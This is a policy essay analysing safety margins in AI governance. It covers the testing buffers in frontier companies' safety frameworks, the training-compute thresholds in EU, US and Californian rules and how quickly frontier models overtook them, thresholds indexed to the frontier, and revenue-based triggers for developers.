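The first company policies contained actual margins, measured in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in method. Anthropic defines it as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. A model trained with twice the computation and methods twice as efficient therefore has four times the effective compute.

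Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, as well as every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss triggering the warning and then grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of 6/4, or 1.5.

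This remainder had to cover the testing period, because Anthropic planned to keep training during the tests. If a training run reached four units of effective compute in four months and continued at the same speed, it would reach six units two months later, so the testers would have two months to finish.

The buffer was far too small to cover the time needed to build safeguards. Anthropic's current policy gives, as an example of a year's progress, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, half the time between the first policy and the activation of the ASL-3 protections. To deal with this, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the level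 of concern, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, had a similar design with less room for error. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The warning tests were supposed to trigger while a model was still at least one such interval away from a critical level. Because this buffer was equal to the interval between tests, a model that just failed to trigger the warning could reach the critical level as the next round of tests began.

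OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required tests at shorter intervals, whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It relied on forecasts rather than a numerical buffer. OpenAI noted that many safeguards "require adequate lead time", and its safety team had to report every month to the company's leaders and board. In one example scenario, the team predicts that a model will reach the "critical" level for hacking within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place.

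| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute | No number |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | 6× or 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4× in effective compute or 6 months of later improvements | No number |
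| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each release that might reach a new threshold | No number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much riskier models | No number |

Anthropic dropped its factor of six in October 2024, after one year, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that this imprecision calls for a substantial safety margin until testing improves, though they do not say how large. Uncertainty about the right size is a reasonable objection to the exact number, but a poor reason to have no minimum.

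OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to releases instead of effective compute. According to the framework, advances in reasoning can bring new abilities with less training than before, which lets OpenAI release better models more often. The company therefore relies on automated tests that it can repeat quickly, and checks them with slower investigations. Tying tests to releases works well for risks that come from users, but does less about theft or sabotage during development. OpenAI can also test a model partway through development if it expects severe risks before release.

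The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to "alert thresholds" that flag a model for closer assessment. The 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds "Tracked Capability Levels", at which the company starts to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches a critical level.

Under Anthropic's current schedule, the information in its latest risk report can be up to seven months old. A report may describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. Seven months is enough time for one doubling if each takes 207 days, or more than two if each takes 89 days. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That period starts only once Anthropic has decided, so the requirement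 shortens the gap only if the company notices the change promptly.

The promise to stop has also weakened. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in specified situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also states that its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

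OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires a halt if a model reaches a critical level for which the company has not yet specified safeguards. A safety margin has to cover the time needed to detect the problem and, unless the developer will reliably stop, the time needed to build safeguards as well. Anthropic's 2023 design relied on a numerical buffer and a promise to pause, but the company has since given up the buffer and then weakened the promise.

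### Which growth rate to plan for

Recent estimates of AI progress have tended to be too low. After February 2025, time horizons doubled about twice as fast as METR's estimate implied, and AISI soon had to shorten its own estimate of the doubling time. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and practised forecasters, said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

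If growth can be twice as fast as the best estimate, a cautious regulator might halve the current doubling time before using the formula. For a 24-month lead time, halving 131 days gives a required ratio of about 2,300, and halving 89 days gives about 87,000. Starting from Opus 4.6, the larger ratio would set the threshold at tasks that take a person roughly 500 years of working time. That threshold would be useless, so a fixed distance cannot protect against every plausible growth rate over two years.

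There are also good reasons to expect growth to slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, doubling about every five and a half months. Companies achieved much of this by spending more, and spending cannot keep growing that fast indefinitely. The fastest doubling times are also based on little data, and Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest slower growth on real research.

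AI's contribution to its own development does not necessarily change this. In July 2026, Anthropic revised one of its thresholds to allow for AI tools speeding up research while other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays constant or falls. The past errors are also weak evidence against a slowdown, because they come from a period when reasoning models changed the trend. A forecaster who now assumes a similar change every year could be as wrong as one who assumed none.

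The evidence therefore supports planning for a range of doubling times at least as wide as 89 to 207 days. The disagreement matters more when the lead time is longer. Over 24 months, the fast end of the range requires a margin 26 times as large as the slow end, so a regulator who expects a slowdown and one who expects rapid growth will choose very different thresholds. Over six months, it requires a margin only a little more than twice as large. Both regulators could then accept a factor of four, provided that developers test often and have most of the safeguards built before the warning comes.

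## Thresholds on training compute

Lawmakers have relied on training compute more than on any other measure of frontier AI. Because they set exact thresholds, the record since 2023 shows how much margin each one left and how quickly models used it up.

### How developers count operations

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) set out two ways to estimate a model's training compute. In the hardware-based method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reached. Ten thousand A100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of top speed perform about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. At 45% they perform 1.1 × 10^25, which is over it. The developer can read the true share from its own logs, but an outsider has to guess it.

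The architecture-based method estimates training compute from the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token of text: two to run the text through the model and four to calculate corrections to the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Epoch AI lists for this model.

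People disagree more about which phases of training to count. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pre-training alone. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of (apart from one small robotics model), so leaving it out hardly changed the total. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting for every version would be a lot of work for little benefit. This practical objection still holds, but the claim that fine-tuning is negligible is weaker now that reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and developers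 put growing amounts of compute into it.

Some systems have no obvious total for training compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, gives the example of a system that combines several separately trained models. Adding up all their compute may exaggerate the risk from any one of them, while counting each alone may miss what they can do together. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method isn't critical, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for the leading companies, but less so for a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

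### Why regulators chose compute

Because large training runs are expensive, developers plan them in detail and know roughly how much compute each will use before it starts. A law can use that estimate to require protection against theft during training.

Heim and Koessler list several other advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and it does not become obsolete as benchmarks do. It is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a company could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful. Training cost also rises with compute. They estimate the price of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level spares universities and most start-ups.

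For a while, compute also made progress fairly predictable. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that researchers had found *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the compute and data used to train a model and its error on the training task. Regulators could estimate roughly what a planned run would produce, and they needed to watch only the few companies that could afford such a run.

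The last advantage is that outsiders can check compute, at least in principle. A company that rents out data centres knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model or its training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and a provider's records do not cover what a developer does in its own data centres or on a rival provider's chips. Counters built into the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

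Ansari found that neither the EU's law nor the American order provided an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, discusses the harder problem of verifying undeclared training runs.

### The original margins

EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023 (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took 5 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was therefore about half of GPT-4's total and a fifth of Gemini's.

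The formula for the time to crossing gives a negative answer when the ratio is below one, which means the frontier has already passed the threshold. At the time of the deal, 10^25 was a fifth of the frontier, or 2.3 doublings below it. At about six months per doubling, the frontier had passed it some 14 months earlier. The negotiators seem to have wanted a threshold below the frontier. The Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold had to be near the frontier but not ahead of it. But the duties for these models began only in August 2025, 20 months after the deal, and the largest runs could grow tenfold in that time.

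The American order of October 2023 left a larger margin. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was 4.8 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, that margin lasts just under a year, until about October 2024.

The first known crossing came a few months later than that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, 16 months after the order. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's total at 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold and nine times Gemini 1.0 Ultra's total. The largest known total grew almost exactly fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, so the assumed growth rate was right. But a regulator who followed public estimates would have seen no new record for 14 months, and then a single model far above the threshold.

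By then President Trump had revoked the order, on his first day in office in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold that September, when frontier models had already exceeded it.

The order also had a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. This threshold had almost no margin, since one model had probably exceeded it by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. They were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because specialised biology models need about a hundred times less compute than general ones and data quality matters more, so a great many laboratories could exceed it.

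### More models above the line

After frontier models exceed a fixed threshold, ordinary models later exceed it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. Epoch AI's data on notable models implied growth of 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean implied 3.4 times a year from then on. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which produced a rate of 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, 30% in 2027 and 2028, and the rest to running models and to experiments.

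Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern that had been stable since 2017. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest account for about 90% of all training compute, models in the next tenfold band account for about 9%, and so on down. They filled each band with models until its compute ran out, then counted the models. They repeated this 1,000 times with different growth rates and sizes for the largest run.

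| By the end of | Models above 10^25 (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast adds 22 models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. It also implies that raising the threshold gives only temporary relief. A move from 10^25 to 10^26, which Ansari notes that a study for the Commission recommended, would cut the 2028 figure from 165 to 81. But 81 is about the number that the lower threshold would catch at the end of 2026, so a tenfold increase turns the clock back by only two years. (A threshold that moves with the largest run would avoid this, at about 15 new models a year.)

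Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted their model to data from those years. Their 2024 result is better evidence because they left that year out of the fit. They got 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI counted 24. However, they had set the size of the year's largest AI model to its estimated value instead of predicting it.

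Epoch AI made a forecast a month later, based on how much companies would invest in the largest training run. It expected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The first number is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts use the same database and would share its errors. In Epoch AI's less likely scenarios, there would be 61 models by 2030 if investment stalls and only one or two companies can afford the largest runs, and 528 if investment booms and many companies can afford them.

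Recent data on chip sales support the slower of Kumar and Manning's two growth rates. Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and that AI developers would use a rising share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The true counts may therefore turn out somewhat below the medians.

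The most detailed public count, by Epoch AI, runs to mid-2025 and includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, plus 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Either 33 or the maximum of 55 would fit the forecast for the end of that year. Epoch AI is highly confident in the compute figures for only nine of the 33 models and classes ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

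The number of models with legal duties will also differ from any of these counts. It could be lower, because some models above the threshold are never on sale in the EU and others may not qualify as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI's database misses some less prominent models and counts all versions built on the same training run as one model, which a regulator might not do. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so an official figure should eventually be available.

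### Less compute for the same ability

As training methods improve, models with dangerous abilities can fall below a fixed threshold, even as ordinary models grow past it. Suppose training a model to reach some worrying ability takes 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut that requirement to a third every year. After three years, a developer would need 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is well below even the EU's threshold.

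Estimates of the annual gain vary widely. A common estimate is threefold, which Anthropic uses in its example of a year's progress. Others are sixfold and, at the high end, between 16-fold and 60-fold.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
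| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how much less compute a new method needs to predict text equally well, while others measure how soon a smaller model matches an older one's benchmark scores. The second approach is likely to give a higher number, because the smaller model may also have had better data or learned from a larger model's answers.

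The fastest rate is hard to believe over a long period. At 60-fold a year, in three years a single A100 chip could reproduce a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, in about two and a half weeks. A rate like that might describe how quickly small developers catch up just after a breakthrough, but a regulator should not assume it will continue for years. The slower estimates are still worrying, because even at threefold a year, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of nine in two years to keep catching models of the same ability.

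Regulators have a reason to raise a threshold as the number of models grows, but also a reason to lower it as efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. A regulator who started at 10^25 FLOP and raised the threshold at that rate would reach 2.1 × 10^26 after two years. One who instead lowered it to match a threefold annual gain in efficiency would reach 1.1 × 10^24, which is 190 times lower.

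Heim and Koessler call the efficiency rate an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, since society may meanwhile get better at coping with a given ability. They add that efficiency can also be a reason to raise a threshold. If start-ups and academics can do much more with 10^25 operations, more of them will want to train models that large, and the duties will apply to people who can less easily afford them. A higher threshold would exempt them but leave more capable models unexamined.

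Regulators could try to avoid the problem by using effective compute, as the early company policies did, but Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure should define it or when in a model's development to measure it. It also can't be known before training, and outsiders would need to see a company's methods to check it. Heim and Koessler consider it better suited to companies' own safety policies.

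### What pre-training no longer explains

The case for compute thresholds assumed that models improve mainly through larger pre-training runs. Caputo argued in January 2025 that this trend was ending. Leading models had been trained on around 15 trillion tokens of text, out of a world supply estimated in one study at 300 trillion, and several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Some researchers disputed that pre-training faced any such limit, but companies had already begun to improve their models by other means.

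One of these is reinforcement learning. The EU and California count it as training compute, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add less ability than one spent on pre-training, or much more. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. But GPT-5 was the stronger model, probably because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base. A threshold between their totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5. Both probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The problem is worst for a threshold close to the frontier, where a modest difference in compute decides which models are covered.

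Heim and Koessler did not expect improvements after pre-training to make up for orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI's o1, released a few months after their paper, came close to doing so. Epoch AI thinks o1's base model was at least as capable as GPT-4o, a model of ordinary size for 2024. Yet o1's ECI score exceeded the June 2024 record by about as much as other models' scores rise in two years, a period in which the compute used for the largest training runs grows roughly twentyfold.

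Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to answer a question. The same model may be harmless when it uses little compute per answer and dangerous when it uses a lot, but its training compute is the same either way.

*Distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem. Training the small model takes little compute, but much of its ability comes from the compute used to train the large one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU's guidelines therefore count the original model's compute too. This closes a large loophole, but it may also give a weak phone model the same total as the powerful model behind it. If the original belongs to another company that has never published its figures, the small model's developer cannot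 calculate the total.

Caputo expected these changes to bring more companies to the frontier by more varied routes. He thought the EU's rules depend in practice on officials knowing which few companies to watch. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25, but only those it has noticed.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, which Cohere's policy paper summarises. Her two main objections were that more compute does not reliably produce more ability and that more ability does not reliably produce more risk.

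Cohere notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But a parameter count does not measure training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A model with 180 billion parameters would use that many on just 670 billion tokens. Cohere makes a stronger case when it argues more generally that cleaner data, better designs and fine-tuning all raise ability with little extra compute. It also warns that developers could exploit this by keeping a model under the threshold and improving it in other ways.

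Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same current may run through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. A small model trained on toxic text can produce toxic text, and a model that summarises hospital notes can do more harm than a similar one that searches a historical archive. Cohere worries that rules about hypothetical dangers will draw safety staff away from these existing problems.

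Heim and Koessler accept much of this, so they want compute used only as a first filter and say that most rules for AI should not depend on it. Biased hiring software, for instance, falls under the parts of the EU's law that deal with particular uses, whatever the size of the model. They object that Hooker pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. When the threshold is a filter, the developer of a harmless model above it spends some time and money on tests, which then show that the model is harmless.

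This answers the objection about harmless models above the threshold better than the one about dangerous models below it, which are never tested. Heim and Koessler reply that nothing else sorts models as early or as cheaply. Cohere would prefer to examine the models that score highest on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. That would keep up with progress, but it would require testing every model first, and only after training was over.

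Epoch AI's attempts to infer compute from benchmark scores offer some evidence on who is right. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which means that compute and ability were still closely related among conventional models of similar efficiency. That error is small enough to separate models trained with 10^24 and 10^26 operations, but too large to separate models trained with 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI did not make estimates for reasoning models, because the extra compute these models use when answering may change the relationship.

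A compute filter can still work if it is set far enough below the models that cause concern, and the tenfold buffer that Heim and Koessler suggest would absorb errors of this size. But if better methods improve efficiency threefold a year, they will use up that buffer in 25 months, or in 15 months if the improvement is sixfold a year.

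## Thresholds tied to the frontier or to the company

A legislature that doesn't want to rewrite a compute threshold every two years has at least two alternatives. It can define the threshold relative to the largest training run, so the threshold rises with the frontier. Or it can impose the duties on large AI companies, whatever the size of the models they train.

### How a frontier-connected threshold works

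A *frontier-connected threshold* is a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe how a regulator could operate one. At the start of each quarter, the regulator finds the most compute used to train any model so far and divides it by ten to set the threshold. The duties apply to every model trained over the next three months with more compute than that, including any that sets a new record.

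At the start of 2025, the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for the first quarter would have been 5 × 10^24, half the EU's. In February xAI released Grok-3, which took 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's table of large training runs, so the threshold would have risen sevenfold in April. Grok 4 followed in July with 5 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in October.

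If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of its size is roughly where the frontier was 18 months earlier. The threshold keeps that lag without new legislation for as long as the growth rate holds.

Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of one-tenth would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Their 90% intervals for individual years start at 6 or 7 models and end between 25 and 35. Kumar and Manning also tested a higher and a lower fraction.

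| Threshold as a share of the largest run | Actual new models, 2020 to 2023 | Median forecast per year, 2025–2028 | Range of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| One-tenth | 7, 19, 16, 11 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| About one-thirtieth | 11, 27, 22, 17 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The median stays level because total compute cancels out of the calculation. Suppose developers spend a total of C operations on training in a year, and the largest model takes a share s of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest account for about 90% of the total. If their average size is 40% of the largest (an illustrative figure), their number is:

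0.9C / (0.4 × sC) = 2.25/s

Growth in C makes the models bigger but doesn't increase their number. That number depends on s, which measures how concentrated training is. If the largest model takes 16% of the year's compute, the formula gives 14 models. At 5% it gives 45, and at 50% it gives four or five. Kumar and Manning let s vary over about this range, which explains much of the width of their intervals.

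The record fits this explanation. In 2020, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in the paper's data, and only seven models came within a factor of ten of the largest. In 2024, the largest model accounted for about 10%, and the paper's simulation puts 31 models within a factor of ten of it. The stable forecast therefore rests on the assumption that concentration will stay within its past range. If many companies reach the frontier together, the regulator will have two or three times as many models to examine as in the median forecast.

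### When the frontier leaves a dangerous model behind

A dangerous model does not become safer when someone trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for a frontier-connected threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

Suppose that training a model with a worrying hacking ability takes 10^26 operations and the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26. The threshold is 5 × 10^25, so the first model with this ability is at twice the threshold. A year later, the threshold has risen to 2.3 × 10^26, while better methods have cut the compute needed for the ability to a third, or 3.3 × 10^25. That is a seventh of the new threshold. At these rates, new models with the ability can start to fall below the threshold after about three months.

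A threshold tied to the frontier is a reasonable way to choose which models to test for new abilities, but it is a bad limit because smaller models can later acquire the same abilities. Once tests on the largest models show that an ability is dangerous, the regulator needs another threshold to cover those smaller models.

Some duties, but not all, can lapse for a model that was above the threshold at its release. A developer that has finished its tests has little reason to repeat them just because the model is still on sale. But someone could still steal or misuse the model, so the duties to protect it and report incidents should continue until there is evidence that it poses little risk. This would be manageable even if no model's duties lapsed, since the medians suggest that about 60 additional models would come under these duties from 2025 to 2028, compared with about 140 under a fixed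 threshold of 10^25.

Keeping old models under these duties is inconsistent, since a new model with the same compute and ability may have none. A fixed floor beneath the moving threshold would reduce the problem. For example, a law could require notification and basic security for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and reserve the full examination for models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The floor would cover more models each year, like any fixed threshold, but its duties would cost little to meet.

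### Secret records and sudden jumps

The regulator also has to know how much compute the largest training run used. Developers often keep this secret, so outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate it. Epoch AI has published two figures for Grok-3, 3.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at either 3.5 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the first threshold and below the second.

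A law could require developers to report the size of their largest runs in confidence. But if the regulator then published a threshold of exactly one-tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn that run's size. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure. Neither measure would help with a developer in a country that refuses to share the information.

Developers cannot know the threshold far in advance either, but they do know that it will not fall unless the regulator corrects an estimate, because the largest run to date never gets smaller. Barring such a correction, a company that plans a run below today's threshold will stay exempt, but one that plans a run just above it may prepare for duties that never apply, or may delay its model in the hope that a rival's larger run will exempt it. The law could remove this incentive to delay by settling each model's status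 on the day its training starts.

A single very large training run can also exempt every other developer. On the higher estimate, Grok-3 used 9.2 times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If it had used about 10% more, the threshold would have risen above every earlier model, and rivals could have kept training models as large as the previous record without any duties.

A regulator could prevent such a jump by tying the threshold to the second-largest run instead of the largest. By public estimates, the second-largest run took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations before Grok-3 and 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) afterwards, so the threshold would have risen by about a third instead of sevenfold or more. A single secret or badly estimated figure would also affect the threshold less.

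Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, under which a model has to outperform every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Neither definition requires knowing a model's training compute, but developers cannot be sure of a model's status until they have tested it.

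Performance-based definitions also respond differently from compute ratios when progress slows. Few new models will beat the best ones from a year earlier, so the Forum's definition will cover very few. With a compute ratio, the number of covered models rises because rivals catch up while the leading developers pause. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a definition based on general ability can also miss a specialised system that is dangerous in one field but scores badly elsewhere. It suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would trigger an audit.

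### Indexed thresholds in other laws

The closest precedent in AI law is an American export rule of January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced *open-weight* model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model.

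The fixed figure applied at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, was trained with less than half that many operations. If someone had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have tripled.

The rule had a matching provision for companies that build on open-weight models. They would have needed a licence only if their additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model. The quarter becomes the higher figure once that model passes 10^26 operations, so both of the rule's moving thresholds would have replaced the fixed ones at the same point.

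This design handles the problem of lapsing duties better than a threshold set at a fraction of the largest run. An export control on a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download an equally good one, so the threshold rose only when the control had lost much of its purpose. However, the comparison was imprecise. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open-weight ones, which does not necessarily mean they used fewer operations. A foreign company could also weaken American controls by publishing a large model, which would raise the threshold.

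The same rule set quotas for AI chip exports that rose on a timetable. Each company's cumulative allocation in each country grew eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that officials meant the figures to stay one generation behind what the most advanced models would need. A timetable gives companies years of notice, but it is still a forecast and fails in the same way as a fixed margin if growth speeds up.

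The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, so nobody learned how well either mechanism would work. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

Older indexed thresholds follow much steadier quantities. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under Article 33, the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large mergers. Its basic threshold of $50 million rises each year with gross national product and reached $126.4 million in 2025.

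These indexes work well because government statisticians publish the underlying figures and no single company can change them much. The merger threshold took two decades to grow about two-and-a-half-fold, while Grok-3 would have raised a threshold tied to the frontier by a larger factor in one day. The EU's 5% rule could still be useful for AI. For example, a regulator could leave the threshold alone until the largest training run had doubled. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the threshold would change about every five or six months.

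### Triggers based on revenue and spending

By August 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). All three laws use a revenue threshold of $500 million to identify the companies with the heaviest duties.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

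The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and argue that characteristics of the company, rather than of its models, should usually decide whether the law applies. They would keep model-based rules in a smaller role, and are open to hybrids in which a model's compute triggers duties for the whole company. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year,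 or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

Supporters of company-based thresholds compare AI companies to banks. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A medicine is easier to regulate as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. A developer may also create risks that don't come from any single model, for example by failing to protect a valuable training method from theft, or by running hundreds of small models together as one system.

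Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based threshold to need changing much less often than a model-based one, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. This is only partly true of budgets. If the compute in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of the largest runs grows about 3.3-fold a year. A tenfold margin would then last 23 months for a threshold set in dollars, compared with 18 months for one set in operations.

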